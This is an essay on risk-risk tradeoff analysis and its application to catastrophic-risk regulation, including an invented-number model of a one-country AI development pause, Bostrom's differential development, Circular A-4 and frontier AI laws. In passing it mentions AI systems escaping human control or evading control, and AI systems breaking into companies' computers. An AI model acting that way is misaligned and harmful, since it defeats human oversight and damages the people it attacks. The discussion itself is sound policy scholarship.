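A pause in AI development that lets a less careful competitor take the lead may increase the danger its supporters wanted to reduce. In *Risk versus Risk*, Graham and Wiener set out a general method for finding such effects. They called the danger a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk", and any danger the measure creates or increases a "countervailing risk".

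In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Wiener compared regulators to doctors ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical care). He cited a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State, which found that treatment injured 3.7 percent of patients and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Across the United States, that rate would mean more than 150,000 deaths a year. Doctors weigh a drug's side effects against the disease, and Wiener wanted officials to do the same with regulations, without refusing every side effect or ignoring them all.

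### Four types of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people:

| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| Different people | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

*What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, describes several of its cases. In one example of an offset, American fuel-economy rules made new cars cheaper to run, so people drove more, which cancelled part of the saving in fuel and exhaust. Chlorine in drinking water is an example of substitution. It kills microbes but may cause cancer, so a water company that uses less of it lowers its customers' risk of cancer but raises their risk of infection. According to the book's chapter on water, the extra disease would probably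 outweigh the benefit.

Recycling lead batteries can transfer the danger of lead poisoning to smelter workers and people who live nearby, because the smelters that recover the lead release some of it into the air.

Fuel-economy rules also produce a transformation, because they led manufacturers to build smaller cars, which protect people less in a crash. The rules reduce the harm from exhaust to everyone who breathes it but increase the risk of injury to people on the road. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), observe that these are often the same people, so one could equally call it a substitution. I don't think the label matters much. The table is most useful as a checklist, because an agency responsible for air pollution will see an offset in its own figures but may never look at deaths on the road.

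Sunstein had counted the deaths that may follow when regulation makes people poorer against the stricter limit on arsenic. Graham and Wiener were reluctant to include these deaths, reasoning that all government spending has this effect. Rascoff and Revesz replied that all kinds of government action have direct side effects too, so this is no reason to treat deaths from lost income differently from direct side effects. The disagreement matters for Sunstein's charge that strong precaution paralyses, because without the deaths from lost income his arsenic example contains no countervailing risk, and the strong principle would require the stricter limit.

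### Comparing the risks

An official who finds a countervailing risk should weigh it against the risk the measure reduces before deciding whether to drop the measure. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, lists what to compare: the probability and severity of each harm, the population exposed, how certain the evidence is, when the harm would occur, and how fairly it falls on different people. The official should also consider the type of harm, because people may fear one kind of death more than another.

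Sometimes one factor is enough to decide. Eating more fish exposes people to traces of toxic chemicals, but the book's chapter on fish found that the cancer risk was tiny compared with the reduction in heart disease. Chlorinating water is a harder case, partly because an infection strikes within days, while a cancer may take decades to appear. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a death thirty years from now counts for about 41 percent of a death today, so discounting strengthens the case for chlorine.

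Airbags show why counting lives may not be enough to judge a precaution. By early 1997, according to figures Wiener took from the American road safety agency, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, a ratio of about five to one. Many people would object to a device that saves adults but kills children, even if it saves more people than it kills.

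One response is to make the airbags weaker, so that they kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. Graham and Wiener pictured such choices as points along a "risk protection frontier", a curve showing the most protection a society can get against one risk for each level of protection against the other. Moving along the curve reduces one risk but increases the other. A "risk-superior" move shifts the whole curve outward, so that both risks can fall. Examples are putting children in the back seat and using airbags that adjust to the passenger's size.

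The search for risk-superior moves is the most valuable part of the method, because people who disagree about how to weigh a child's life against several adults' can still agree that children should ride in the back seat. Esty found the central advice, to "treat the whole patient", too abstract to be of much use. He had a point, since officials can't get a better airbag design from a checklist, but using one may still stop them from accepting a bad trade-off before anyone has looked for a better option.

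An official also needs to know when to stop looking for side effects, since each one has side effects of its own. Wiener considers further analysis worthwhile as long as the likely improvement in the decision outweighs the expense and delay of the study.

### Catastrophes caused by preventing catastrophes

That stopping rule could easily mislead someone working on catastrophes, because the side effects that seem too remote to study may be no more remote than the danger itself. Wiener made this point in his 2005 review of Posner's book, writing that it would be "ironic and mistaken" for someone who complains that people neglect unlikely disasters to neglect the ones that a precaution might cause.

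Wiener gave several examples, without estimating how likely they were. Posner's tax on greenhouse gases might encourage a switch to nuclear fusion, which could carry some very small risk of catastrophe. Trying to deflect an asteroid might make the collision worse, break the asteroid into pieces that were more likely to hit the Earth, or bring back an alien pathogen. Invading Iraq to disarm terrorists might recruit new ones and lead to the theft of biological weapons in the chaos. Posner had mentioned the problem briefly, but he treated it as a partial form of cost-benefit analysis, whereas Wiener wanted officials to examine a measure's effects on the whole range of risks.

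Even a tiny side effect can cancel the benefit of a precaution. The two-kilometre asteroid has an estimated 1-in-250,000 chance of striking in any year. If a defence system removed that risk completely but raised the yearly chance of an equally deadly war by 1 in 250,000, the expected number of deaths would not change, and nobody can measure a change that small in the chance of war.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), studied a real version of this problem in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (2019). He considered whether a programme to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would lower or raise the total risk. He began with the asteroid risk, counting only the protection that nuclear explosives would add to other deflection methods. He found that if governments also use those other methods, they may need nuclear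 explosives only for the largest asteroids and for those discovered very late.

If other methods could deal with nine-tenths of the risk from two-kilometre asteroids (an invented figure), nuclear explosives would remove only the remaining tenth. It would then take a smaller increase in the yearly chance of an equally deadly war, 1 in 2.5 million, to cancel the benefit.

Baum next examined how a deflection programme might affect violent conflict, for instance through its effect on nuclear disarmament or on the likelihood that someone uses nuclear weapons in violence. He could not establish even the direction of the effect, because nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive but may also deter countries from starting one. If deterrence works well enough, keeping some nuclear explosives for asteroids might reduce the danger of war.

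He therefore reached no firm conclusion about the total risk. In GCRI's *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, his summary of the paper, he judges with low confidence that a nuclear programme would tend to increase that risk. The analysis still helps with the decision because it separates the part of the risk that astronomers can largely quantify from the part that nobody can. It also favours non-nuclear methods wherever they are sufficient, since they protect against asteroids without giving anyone a reason to keep warheads.

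Even those methods may have a countervailing risk. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the worry, which Carl Sagan popularised in the 1990s, that anyone who could steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

Baum, a researcher on global catastrophe, used risk-risk analysis directly in his study. His use of the term doesn't prove that he learned the method from Graham and Wiener, because the economist Lester Lave had explained the "risk-risk" idea in 1981. But Baum published in *Risk Analysis*, the journal for which Wiener wrote his 2020 essay, so he was at least working in the same field. GCRI's summary lists advanced AI among the other cases that need this kind of analysis, because AI could reduce several risks and create new ones.

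### The charge of bias against regulation

Someone who looks only for countervailing risks will find only reasons to do less. Rascoff and Revesz made this their main criticism, and proposed that officials give equal attention to "ancillary benefits", a measure's unintended reductions in other risks. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Policies against greenhouse gases also tend to reduce ordinary air pollution.

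They attributed the omission to the method's history. Risk tradeoff analysis gained ground in Washington during two periods of hostility to regulation, after Reagan's election in 1980 and after the Republican victories in Congress in 1994. It also helped opponents of regulation when a statute barred agencies from considering costs. In 1992 the Office of Management and Budget held up a workplace health rule, arguing that its cost would lower workers' incomes and so damage their health. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics", and the office backed down.

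The courts gave such arguments more weight. Companies challenging a limit on ground-level ozone argued that ozone protects people from ultraviolet light, and that the Environmental Protection Agency had ignored the extra skin cancers and cataracts that less ozone might cause. In 1999 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to consider these harms. The agency did so, and in 2001 proposed keeping the limit because the harm was negligible compared with the benefits. In this case the method caused a delay and some extra work but did not weaken the rule.

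Graham and Wiener mentioned "coincident risk reductions" in their book, where a measure happens to reduce other risks too, but they expected these to be less common than countervailing risks. They reasoned that a well-organised group will ask the government to remove a danger, and an official who wants to please it may let the danger fall on people who have no voice in the decision. Officials have no similar incentive to provide accidental benefits. An official who noticed one would try to get political support in return, or trim the measure to avoid providing the benefit without that support.

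Rascoff and Revesz answered each step. The argument about missing voices can apply only when a risk moves to different people, so it doesn't cover offsets and substitutions. Regulators also usually hear from several opposing groups. A group that wants protection has no particular wish to harm others, and has good reason to prefer a measure that also benefits other people, because they may become allies. Officials often can't trim those extra benefits from a measure. A limit on sulphur dioxide that also reduces greenhouse gases will do so whether or not the people who benefit have given the official anything in return. Trimming would also take effort, which an official who won't work to protect strangers from harm is unlikely to make.

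I find this convincing. It rebuts the reason Graham and Wiener gave for expecting fewer side benefits than side harms, but it doesn't show that side benefits are as common, which would require counting actual cases.

In his replies, Wiener in effect defended his intentions and accepted the principle. He had already insisted in his 1998 article, before the criticism, that concern about countervailing risks "has no political brand". Conservatives may worry about the side effects of environmental rules, he wrote, and liberals about those of dams, police chases and long prison sentences. In California in 1994, for instance, about a quarter of 8,074 police chases ended in a collision, and 12 of the 39 people killed were bystanders. He also thought it almost certain that risk regulation had done more good than harm overall.

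In his 2020 essay he wrote that a full analysis should include "co-benefits" as well as countervailing harms, and cited the pages where the 1995 book mentions such benefits. He credited Revesz, with a later co-author, for developing the point further. The essay doesn't defend the claim that such benefits are rarer. The two sides now agree on the principle, but an official who follows only the 1995 checklist may still produce a one-sided list.

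### A pause by one country's developers

Suppose the country with the most advanced AI companies orders them to stop training more powerful systems for two years. The target risk is that one of these companies builds a system that escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe.

The clearest countervailing risk is that companies elsewhere catch up and build such a system first, perhaps with less care. This is an offset, meaning the same harm to the same people, because extinction would kill everybody. The pause could also let a rival government gain lasting power over other countries, or the government that ordered the pause might exempt its own laboratories and end up with the only advanced systems in the country. Finally, people would lose whatever good the systems would have done in those two years, including any life-saving treatments.

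The side benefits of a pause belong on the same list. Researchers could publish safety methods during the pause, and rivals might adopt them. Countries would have more time to negotiate an agreement. If rivals learn by copying the leading systems, a pause by the leaders would also slow the rivals down a little.

The following calculation shows how these effects combine. All its numbers are invented. Somebody will build a dangerous system, and without a pause there is an 80 percent chance that it will be the leading country's companies and a 20 percent chance that it will be their rivals. The system carries a 10 percent risk of extinction if the leaders build it first and 15 percent if the rivals do. The total risk is

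0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%

Two years of research lowers the leaders' figure to 7 percent. But the pause also raises the rivals' chance of being first by an amount x. The total risk becomes

(0.8 − x) × 7% + (0.2 + x) × 15% = 8.6% + 8% × x

This equals 11 percent when x is 0.3. The pause therefore reduces the risk of extinction as long as it raises the rivals' chance of being first by less than 30 percentage points, from 20 percent to something below 50 percent.

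The other effects can go into the same sum if people are willing to express them as an equivalent risk of extinction. Suppose they consider the danger of lasting domination by a rival government as bad as another 4 points of risk whenever the rivals are first. Suppose the delay costs 48 million lives, which is 0.6 percent of 8 billion people. And suppose the rivals adopt enough of the published research to lower their own risk of extinction from 15 to 13 percent. Adding these one at a time gives:

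| Effects counted | Total without a pause | Total with a pause, if rivals gain no ground | Break-even rise in rivals' chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 11.0% | 8.6% | 30 points |
| Also domination by a rival | 11.8% | 9.4% | 20 points |
| Also lives lost through delay | 11.8% | 10.0% | 15 points |
| Also safety research that rivals adopt | 11.8% | 9.6% | 22 points |

This example illustrates Rascoff and Revesz's criticism. An opponent of the pause who counts every side harm and no side benefit gets a break-even increase of 15 points in the rivals' chance. A supporter who counts only extinction and the research that rivals adopt gets 47. Counting everything gives 22. If the pause raised the rivals' chance by 30 points, it would therefore do harm, but the supporter would call it a success.

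The result depends most on what the two years achieve and how dangerous the rivals are. If the research doesn't lower the risk, the pause can only do harm on these assumptions, because any ground the rivals gain makes things worse. If the rivals' systems are no more dangerous than the leaders' would have been without a pause, the pause can't increase the risk of extinction, even if the rivals are certain to be first. I suspect many disagreements about a one-country pause come from disagreement about these two inputs, and a person can be quite sure that AI is dangerous and still be unsure about both.

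A single total also obscures who would bear each harm. Delay would hurt the old and the sick most, while the danger from a rival's system would fall on everyone, including people in countries that had no say in the pause. Graham and Wiener's point about missing voices applies almost unchanged, since a government accountable to its own voters has little reason to consider the effects on anyone else.

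Two alternatives might be risk-superior. If both countries paused under an agreement that each could verify, neither would gain ground, and the total would stay at about 9.6 percent even if the rivals' own research achieved nothing more. Alternatively, the leading country could pause for less time than its lead, so that rivals could not overtake it. But an agreement might push some work into secret laboratories, and a government that overestimates its lead will discover the mistake too late.

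### Differential technological development

Nick Bostrom had proposed a related way of comparing risks in his founding paper of 2002. He thought people could rarely block a profitable technology permanently, but could influence which technologies arrive first. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. In biology, for example, that means speeding up work on vaccines and sensors and delaying biological weapons.

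Bostrom applied the idea to superintelligence and to nanotechnology, by which he meant machines of molecular size that might copy themselves out of control. He concluded that superintelligence should come first, because it could help defend against nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He argued that people would face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later in either case.

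Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and nanotechnology 5 percent, but that the nanotechnology risk falls to 1 percent if superintelligence already exists. The total risk is 14.5 percent if nanotechnology comes first and 10.9 percent if superintelligence does, so the order matters even though both technologies are developed either way.

By 2014, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave more weight to the countervailing risk that an earlier arrival leaves less time to learn how to control the system. In the example, hurrying would be a mistake if it raised the risk from superintelligence above about 13.6 percent. He also considered whether to encourage research on copying a whole human brain into a computer, which might be a safer route. But such research might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods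 without copying a particular mind. He thought this might be more dangerous than ordinary AI. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this is an offset, a precaution that brings back the danger it was meant to avoid.

Bostrom's approach is less open to accusations of bias than theirs, because it starts with how one technology can reduce the risks of another. It is also narrower, because it ranks technologies mainly by their effect on existential risk and does not separately account for who bears the harm or how certain the evidence is.

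Neither of Bostrom's texts has been shown to cite *Risk versus Risk*, so neither can count as engaging with it. His argument about the order of technologies uses neither the book's four types nor its cases. If the citations are indeed missing, Bostrom rederived the general idea of weighing one risk against another, but that idea is too common to be much evidence of where he got it. The one clear citation comes from the other direction, in Wiener's 2020 essay, which cites Bostrom, along with Posner and Sunstein, for the view that existential risks are the strongest case for acting in advance. The essay then repeats that the precautions may cause catastrophes of their own.

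## Giving the work to institutions

Comparing a precaution with its side effects takes staff and data, and acting on the result takes legal power. Posner wanted new institutions to provide all three. Wiener called the reforms Posner proposed in *Catastrophe* "deliberately provocative", and some still are, such as limiting civil liberties to stop bioterrorists.

### Posner's board and agencies

Posner suggested that Congress consider a federal board to review research in fields such as high-energy physics. The board could forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival. Physicists who stood to gain from a project, as Brookhaven's did, would no longer assess its safety themselves.

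A second body, an international environmental agency, would monitor and enforce agreements between countries. Parson noted that climate change already had two treaties in force and policies in dozens of jurisdictions, so the agency would have had something to enforce from the start. Posner also wanted a tax on emissions. He expected it to disrupt the economy only a little at first, because people can't quickly replace their cars and power stations, but to give companies a strong reason to develop cleaner technology. Parson thought the tax roughly right but complained that Posner gave no rate or timetable. Posner also ignored published estimates that holding carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level would cost between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of future GDP.

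An international bioweapons agency would coordinate investigations and enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, but it provides no inspectors. According to Parson, about ten countries had known or suspected weapons programmes, and dozens had suitable laboratories. He approved of both international agencies, although he was scathing about much of the book's reasoning.

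Wiener thought cost-benefit analysis might well persuade experts and funders to cancel an accelerator or pay for asteroid detection. He expected abrupt climate change and bioterrorism to require broader social change too. Much of the difference is in how many people have to cooperate. A few officials can close a collider, but nobody can withdraw the knowledge of how to alter a virus. Parson described that knowledge as cheap, widely dispersed and closely tied to beneficial uses. AI partly resembles both cases. Training the most powerful models takes enormous data centres, which a government can find and count. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them.

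### Decisions that numbers may not settle

Parson's doubt about using arithmetic to stop a line of research applies to Posner's board. People have to make the choice together, and some would see a halt as mature restraint, others as a return to superstition. Parson also pointed out that America and Europe had both chosen to go ahead, when Posner thought stopping was obviously right. An elected legislature has a better claim to decide such a question than a board of risk analysts, which has no special authority on it.

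The board could still be useful if it established the facts on which the legislature would decide. Parson conceded that the choice could go either way if the hypothetical numbers were extreme enough. CERN's bound on the strangelet risk was 1 in 500 million a year, which is small enough that a person's view of science could decide whether they accept it. The median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 5 percent chance to extinction or a similar disaster. Few people would knowingly accept that risk for the sake of knowledge, so the argument about AI is much more about whether the number is right. Parson was also writing about research as an end in itself, whereas most of what people hope to get from AI is in the applications, and he thought the applications of knowledge easier to value in money.

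Parson's other objection is harder to answer. He saw no obvious way to design a process for limiting dangerous biology that was both secret and fair. Someone has to judge which measures work, and parts of that discussion have to be secret, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. Parson agreed with Posner that scientists too readily treat their own freedom as essential to a free society, and that a successful attack would bring far harsher restrictions than anyone was then proposing. But he didn't think the advocates of security had shown that they could be trusted with liberty.

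### Foresight and revision

Where knowledge was poor, Wiener wanted regulators to plan to learn more. In a 2019 article, he and the economist Lori Bennear argued for adaptive regulation, in which officials decide at the outset how they will monitor a rule and when they will revise it. One existing example in American law is the Clean Air Act, which, according to Mondaq, requires the EPA to review every eight years how strict its emission standards for new sources are.

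This kind of revision works well for a hazard that causes regular, survivable accidents. With a rare catastrophe, there are no accidents to learn from, or only one, which is why Wiener paired revision with foresight. Officials have to learn from near misses, laboratory tests and models of what might happen. They also need to schedule reviews to suit the hazard. If a regulator had written a rule for AI in 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT model, and first reviewed it eight years later, AI systems would already have broken into other companies' computers by the time of the review.

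Revising rules has drawbacks too. A company may put off an investment if the rule behind it could change, and each review gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. These are reasons to choose the interval between reviews carefully, but they don't justify a permanent rule for a technology that nobody understands well.

Wiener also saw a use for an existing office, the Office of Management and Budget. It had traditionally used cost-benefit analysis only to turn down costly regulations. By the time he reviewed Posner's book, it had begun sending "prompt letters", which urged agencies to adopt new rules whose benefits looked greater than their costs. In principle, the office could have sent one about asteroids or laboratory accidents.

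### What Circular A-4 does

Circular A-4 is the closest thing American regulators have to a shared manual. An agency planning a major rule has to explain why the rule is needed, describe what would happen without it, compare several alternatives, and estimate the costs and benefits of each. OMB has issued similar guidance since the 1980s.

The circular covers only formal rules. An agency can fund research on dangerous pathogens or handle nuclear weapons without writing a rule, so it need never analyse those activities under the circular. The circular is also a guide to judging rules that agencies have already proposed, and no agency will propose a rule to address a risk it has not noticed.

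### Phillips-Robins's three proposals

Phillips-Robins designed his 2022 proposals around these two gaps. He estimated that Congress explicitly requires about a third of regulations and that most of the others are routine updates. He knew of no public regulatory analysis that tried to estimate the value of preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or a hostile AI. The Supreme Court had allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to treat a small and uncertain risk of disaster as zero.

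He first proposed amending Circular A-4 to have agencies use cost-benefit analysis supported by qualitative arguments, the approach he had defended against the precautionary principle. He had theoretical objections to precaution, and he also thought cost-benefit analysis was too well established to replace. He wanted to keep agencies from taking risky actions carelessly, but he worried that reviewers would demand impossible precision from anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe.

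The amendment would cover only formal rules, so he also drafted non-binding principles for all departments and agencies. Each should keep a register of the catastrophic risks in its field and look for ways to reduce them. None should dismiss a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

Phillips-Robins therefore added language for an executive order. It would require every agency with a relevant risk to send the White House an annual plan containing experts' estimates of the risk's probability and size, the uncertainty in those estimates, and proposals for action. He hoped that having to give reasons would improve the decisions, and that public reports would draw the attention of Congress and voters.

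An annual catastrophe plan could easily become a formality. Clinton's 1993 order already required agencies to hold annual meetings to set priorities, and Phillips-Robins himself found that these had become rote and had little effect on policy. Publishing the plans would help only if somebody outside the government read them and complained.

None of this depends much on the institutions Posner proposed. Posner wanted a board that could reject projects, while Phillips-Robins wanted existing agencies to explain their decisions. Phillips-Robins's approach costs less and is easier to adopt, but an agency could comply fully and still let a dangerous project go ahead.

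### The revision of 2023

In April 2023 the Biden administration published a draft circular on regulatory analysis. A footnote encouraged analysts to consider whether a regulation involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Planned Updates to U.S. Regulatory Analysis Methods* welcomed changes that seemed likely to favour policies against catastrophic risks. The post also mentioned a 2022 writing competition, run by the Legal Priorities Project, on improving methods of regulatory analysis. People concerned with existential risk were therefore paying attention to these methods before the draft appeared.

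In its comment to OMB, *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023), the Institute for Law and AI welcomed the footnote but wanted it to have more force. The draft told agencies to look far enough ahead to include all the important effects likely to occur, and an official could read "likely" as permission to leave out a 1-in-10,000 disaster. The institute asked OMB to say that important and likely effects include catastrophic threats even of very low probability, and to set a minimum period that every analysis must cover. It also wanted OMB to treat any rule that might change a catastrophic risk as significant, however little money was involved.

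To support the point about low probabilities, Winter and colleagues cited Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* on the availability heuristic. They cited three other sources on the same biases in the same note, so the argument does not depend on Sunstein. This is a strange use of his article, because irreversible harm is one of its two main subjects and the comment discusses such harm elsewhere. There, they started from the draft circular's own advice to consider option value and asked for instructions on how to calculate it. They mentioned that releasing the weights of a powerful AI model may be irreversible.

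Winter and colleagues drew directly on existential risk research in their comment, citing the paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg on flawed arguments when they asked for better guidance on uncertain models.

The most debatable suggestion from Winter and colleagues was a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. They acknowledged an objection from Sunstein and Arden Rowell, that a zero rate can lead officials to postpone protection. Suppose $10 million spent today saves one life. Invested at 3 percent for ten years, it becomes $13.4 million, which saves 1.34 lives if the price of saving a life hasn't changed. An official who values lives equally in both years should wait, and in ten years he should wait again for the same reason. Winter and colleagues replied that discounting assumes people can invest a resource and have more of it later, which they can't do with something they have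 permanently destroyed. This is a fair answer when the loss is a species or a civilisation. The official's calculation also leaves out the chance that the catastrophe happens while the money is invested.

They were less convincing about Britain, whose discount rate includes an allowance for catastrophe that they admired as a form of risk aversion. But the allowance, 1 percentage point of the 3.5 percent rate, makes future benefits count for less. It reduces the present value of a benefit fifty years away by about 38 percent. That is reasonable for a bridge that may no longer be standing by then, but it treats the danger as fixed and so leaves out the benefit of a policy that would reduce it.

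OMB issued the final circular on 9 November 2023. Cordes, who had been one of eight peer reviewers, supported a revision with some caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB raised the main discount rate from the draft's 1.7 percent to 2 percent. The final version dropped the 7 percent rate, and its rates for the distant future fell gradually to 1.1 percent.

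The lower discount rate mattered more for catastrophes than any footnote did. At a constant 2 percent, a loss of $1 million a hundred years from now is worth about $138,000 today, which is more than two and a half times its value at 3 percent and about 120 times its value at 7 percent.

### What applies now

The 2023 circular applied to most proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), requiring OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 circular. OMB did so in February. Agencies again use rates of 3 and 7 percent, and EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the EPA then changed the rate its staff use to estimate the health benefits of cleaner air.

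The reinstated 2003 circular now operates alongside the order's ten-for-one rule. A safety rule might, for example, cost biological laboratories $50 million a year and prevent an expected loss of $5 billion. Its benefits would far exceed its costs under the circular, but the order would also require the agency to find ten existing rules to repeal, with savings that cover the $50 million. If those ten rules were preventing harm, repealing them would create countervailing risks of the kind Graham and Wiener described. The order does not require anyone to total those risks, although a major repeal normally needs its own analysis.

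The order exempts rules on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration functions. A rule against bioterrorism might therefore be exempt from the ten-for-one test, while a rule against laboratory accidents involving the same pathogen would not be. The order also counts guidance documents and policy statements as regulations, so an agency that published advice on a catastrophic risk might have to identify ten existing regulations to repeal.

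The Department of Transportation has since made this harder to undo. National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026) reports that the department wrote the ten-for-one requirement for significant rules into its own regulations, effective 27 May 2026. A later president could revoke Trump's order with a signature, but the department would have to change its regulations separately. The regulations also require either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why the safety need makes one unnecessary.

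A separate manual, Circular A-94, covers federal spending, and the Biden administration revised it along similar lines. Robinson found that the revised version was still in place in 2025. She observed that the costs of direct federal spending are less visible than those of regulation, which may be why the revision attracted less opposition. A decision to buy asteroid telescopes could therefore fall under newer guidance than a decision to regulate laboratories.

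### The Act of 2022 and the RAND assessment

Congress instead enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale, which is close to the threshold Parson preferred.

The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment within a year and another every ten years. They had to collect experts' estimates of the risk over the next thirty years, with likelihood and consequences shown separately. The list of threats covered severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and dangers from emerging technologies. The Act also required a plan for keeping people alive after a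 catastrophe. Winter and colleagues cited the Act in support of their comment, arguing that the assessment would make it easier for agencies to identify such risks.

RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, most of a year late. The report covered artificial intelligence instead of emerging technologies in general. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been increasing and would probably increase further over the next decade, mainly because of human activity.

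On AI, the assessment focused largely on how the technology could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. It also considered whether AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people without effective control over their own affairs. RAND had geological and astronomical records for supervolcanoes and asteroids but no such record for AI, and it did not offer a comparable probability.

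The assessment resembles the annual plan that Phillips-Robins wanted, except that one department produces it once a decade. That is far too slow for AI by Wiener's standard. The Act also requires officials to describe the risks and prepare for the aftermath, but it does not set out how an agency should decide whether a particular rule is worth having. RAND addressed costs and benefits for AI in a separate 2025 study.

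### Frontier AI laws

The laws that now bind developers of the most advanced AI came from state legislatures and the European Union, to which Circular A-4 does not apply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Posner's definition of catastrophe excluded an epidemic that killed at least 20 million people, 400,000 times California's figure. The Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, which puts 50 deaths at $710 million, reasonably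 close to the state's threshold for property damage.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

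The word "unreasonable" could have led courts to apply cost-benefit analysis, because American judges often use Learned Hand's test, which Posner recommended for decades, to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. Without that word, the law mainly requires a developer to publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to do what it has published. It doesn't require the developer to weigh costs.

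The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. A risk qualifies if it can spread widely and significantly affect the European market through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must assess and reduce such risks. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after the European Commission had published an assessment of costs and benefits with its 2021 proposal for the Act.

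| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Close to California's definition | Large-scale effects on the market, health, safety, security, rights or society; no fixed number |
| Must developers weigh costs and benefits? | No | No | No, though EU institutions must act proportionately |
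| Must anyone consider countervailing risks? | No | No | No such duty for general-purpose models |

The last row matters, for example, when a company withholds a model because it is good at finding flaws in software. Withholding the model makes attacks less likely, but it also keeps the model from people who would use it to repair those flaws. None of these laws requires the company to compare the two effects.

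California does recognise one countervailing risk, that publishing information can itself cause harm. A developer may remove passages from the documents it publishes if they would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, but the public has to trust it about the rest. Parson had found the same problem of trust in the control of dangerous biology.

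## Checking whether early AI governance research used this scholarship

California, New York and the European Union regulate the most advanced AI without requiring developers to weigh costs or side effects, although Posner and Wiener wanted officials to weigh both. Legislators may have ignored the idea, or the researchers who first warned about AI may never have taken it up, and so never passed it on. Checking what those researchers cited would test the second explanation.

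Two papers by Nick Bostrom, published in 2002 and 2013, are the natural place to start. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace the standard definitions of existential risk to these papers and count 1,046 citations of the two together. For each paper, a researcher can search the reference list for the legal scholars, read every passage that names them, and ask whether the argument would change without the citation. Publication dates can also rule out some influences, since an argument that Bostrom made in 2002 can't have come from a book that Posner published in 2004.

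### Bostrom's paper of 2002

The reference list of Bostrom's *Existential Risks* has 104 entries, none by Posner, Sunstein or Wiener. This is mostly because *Catastrophe* and Sunstein's books on catastrophic precaution came out later. But Graham and Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* came out seven years before Bostrom's paper. Bostrom had also been reading in the same field, since he cites three articles from the journal *Risk Analysis*, on discounting, ranking risks and how people perceive risks.

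Bostrom reached several of the legal scholars' conclusions before they published them. He argued that trial and error can't work for existential risks, because nobody can learn from the error. Wiener later called this the best case for early precaution. Bostrom also described protection against extinction as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. He took this idea from two works of economics. Posner's point about small countries leaving precautions to large ones rests on the same reasoning.

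The closest match concerns dangerous experiments. Bostrom suggested appointing a public watchdog with authority to commission advance reviews of hazardous physics experiments. He complained that such reviews were ad hoc and often depended on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. Two years later Posner made the same complaint about Brookhaven and proposed his federal board, which would have had more power than Bostrom's watchdog because it could forbid a project.

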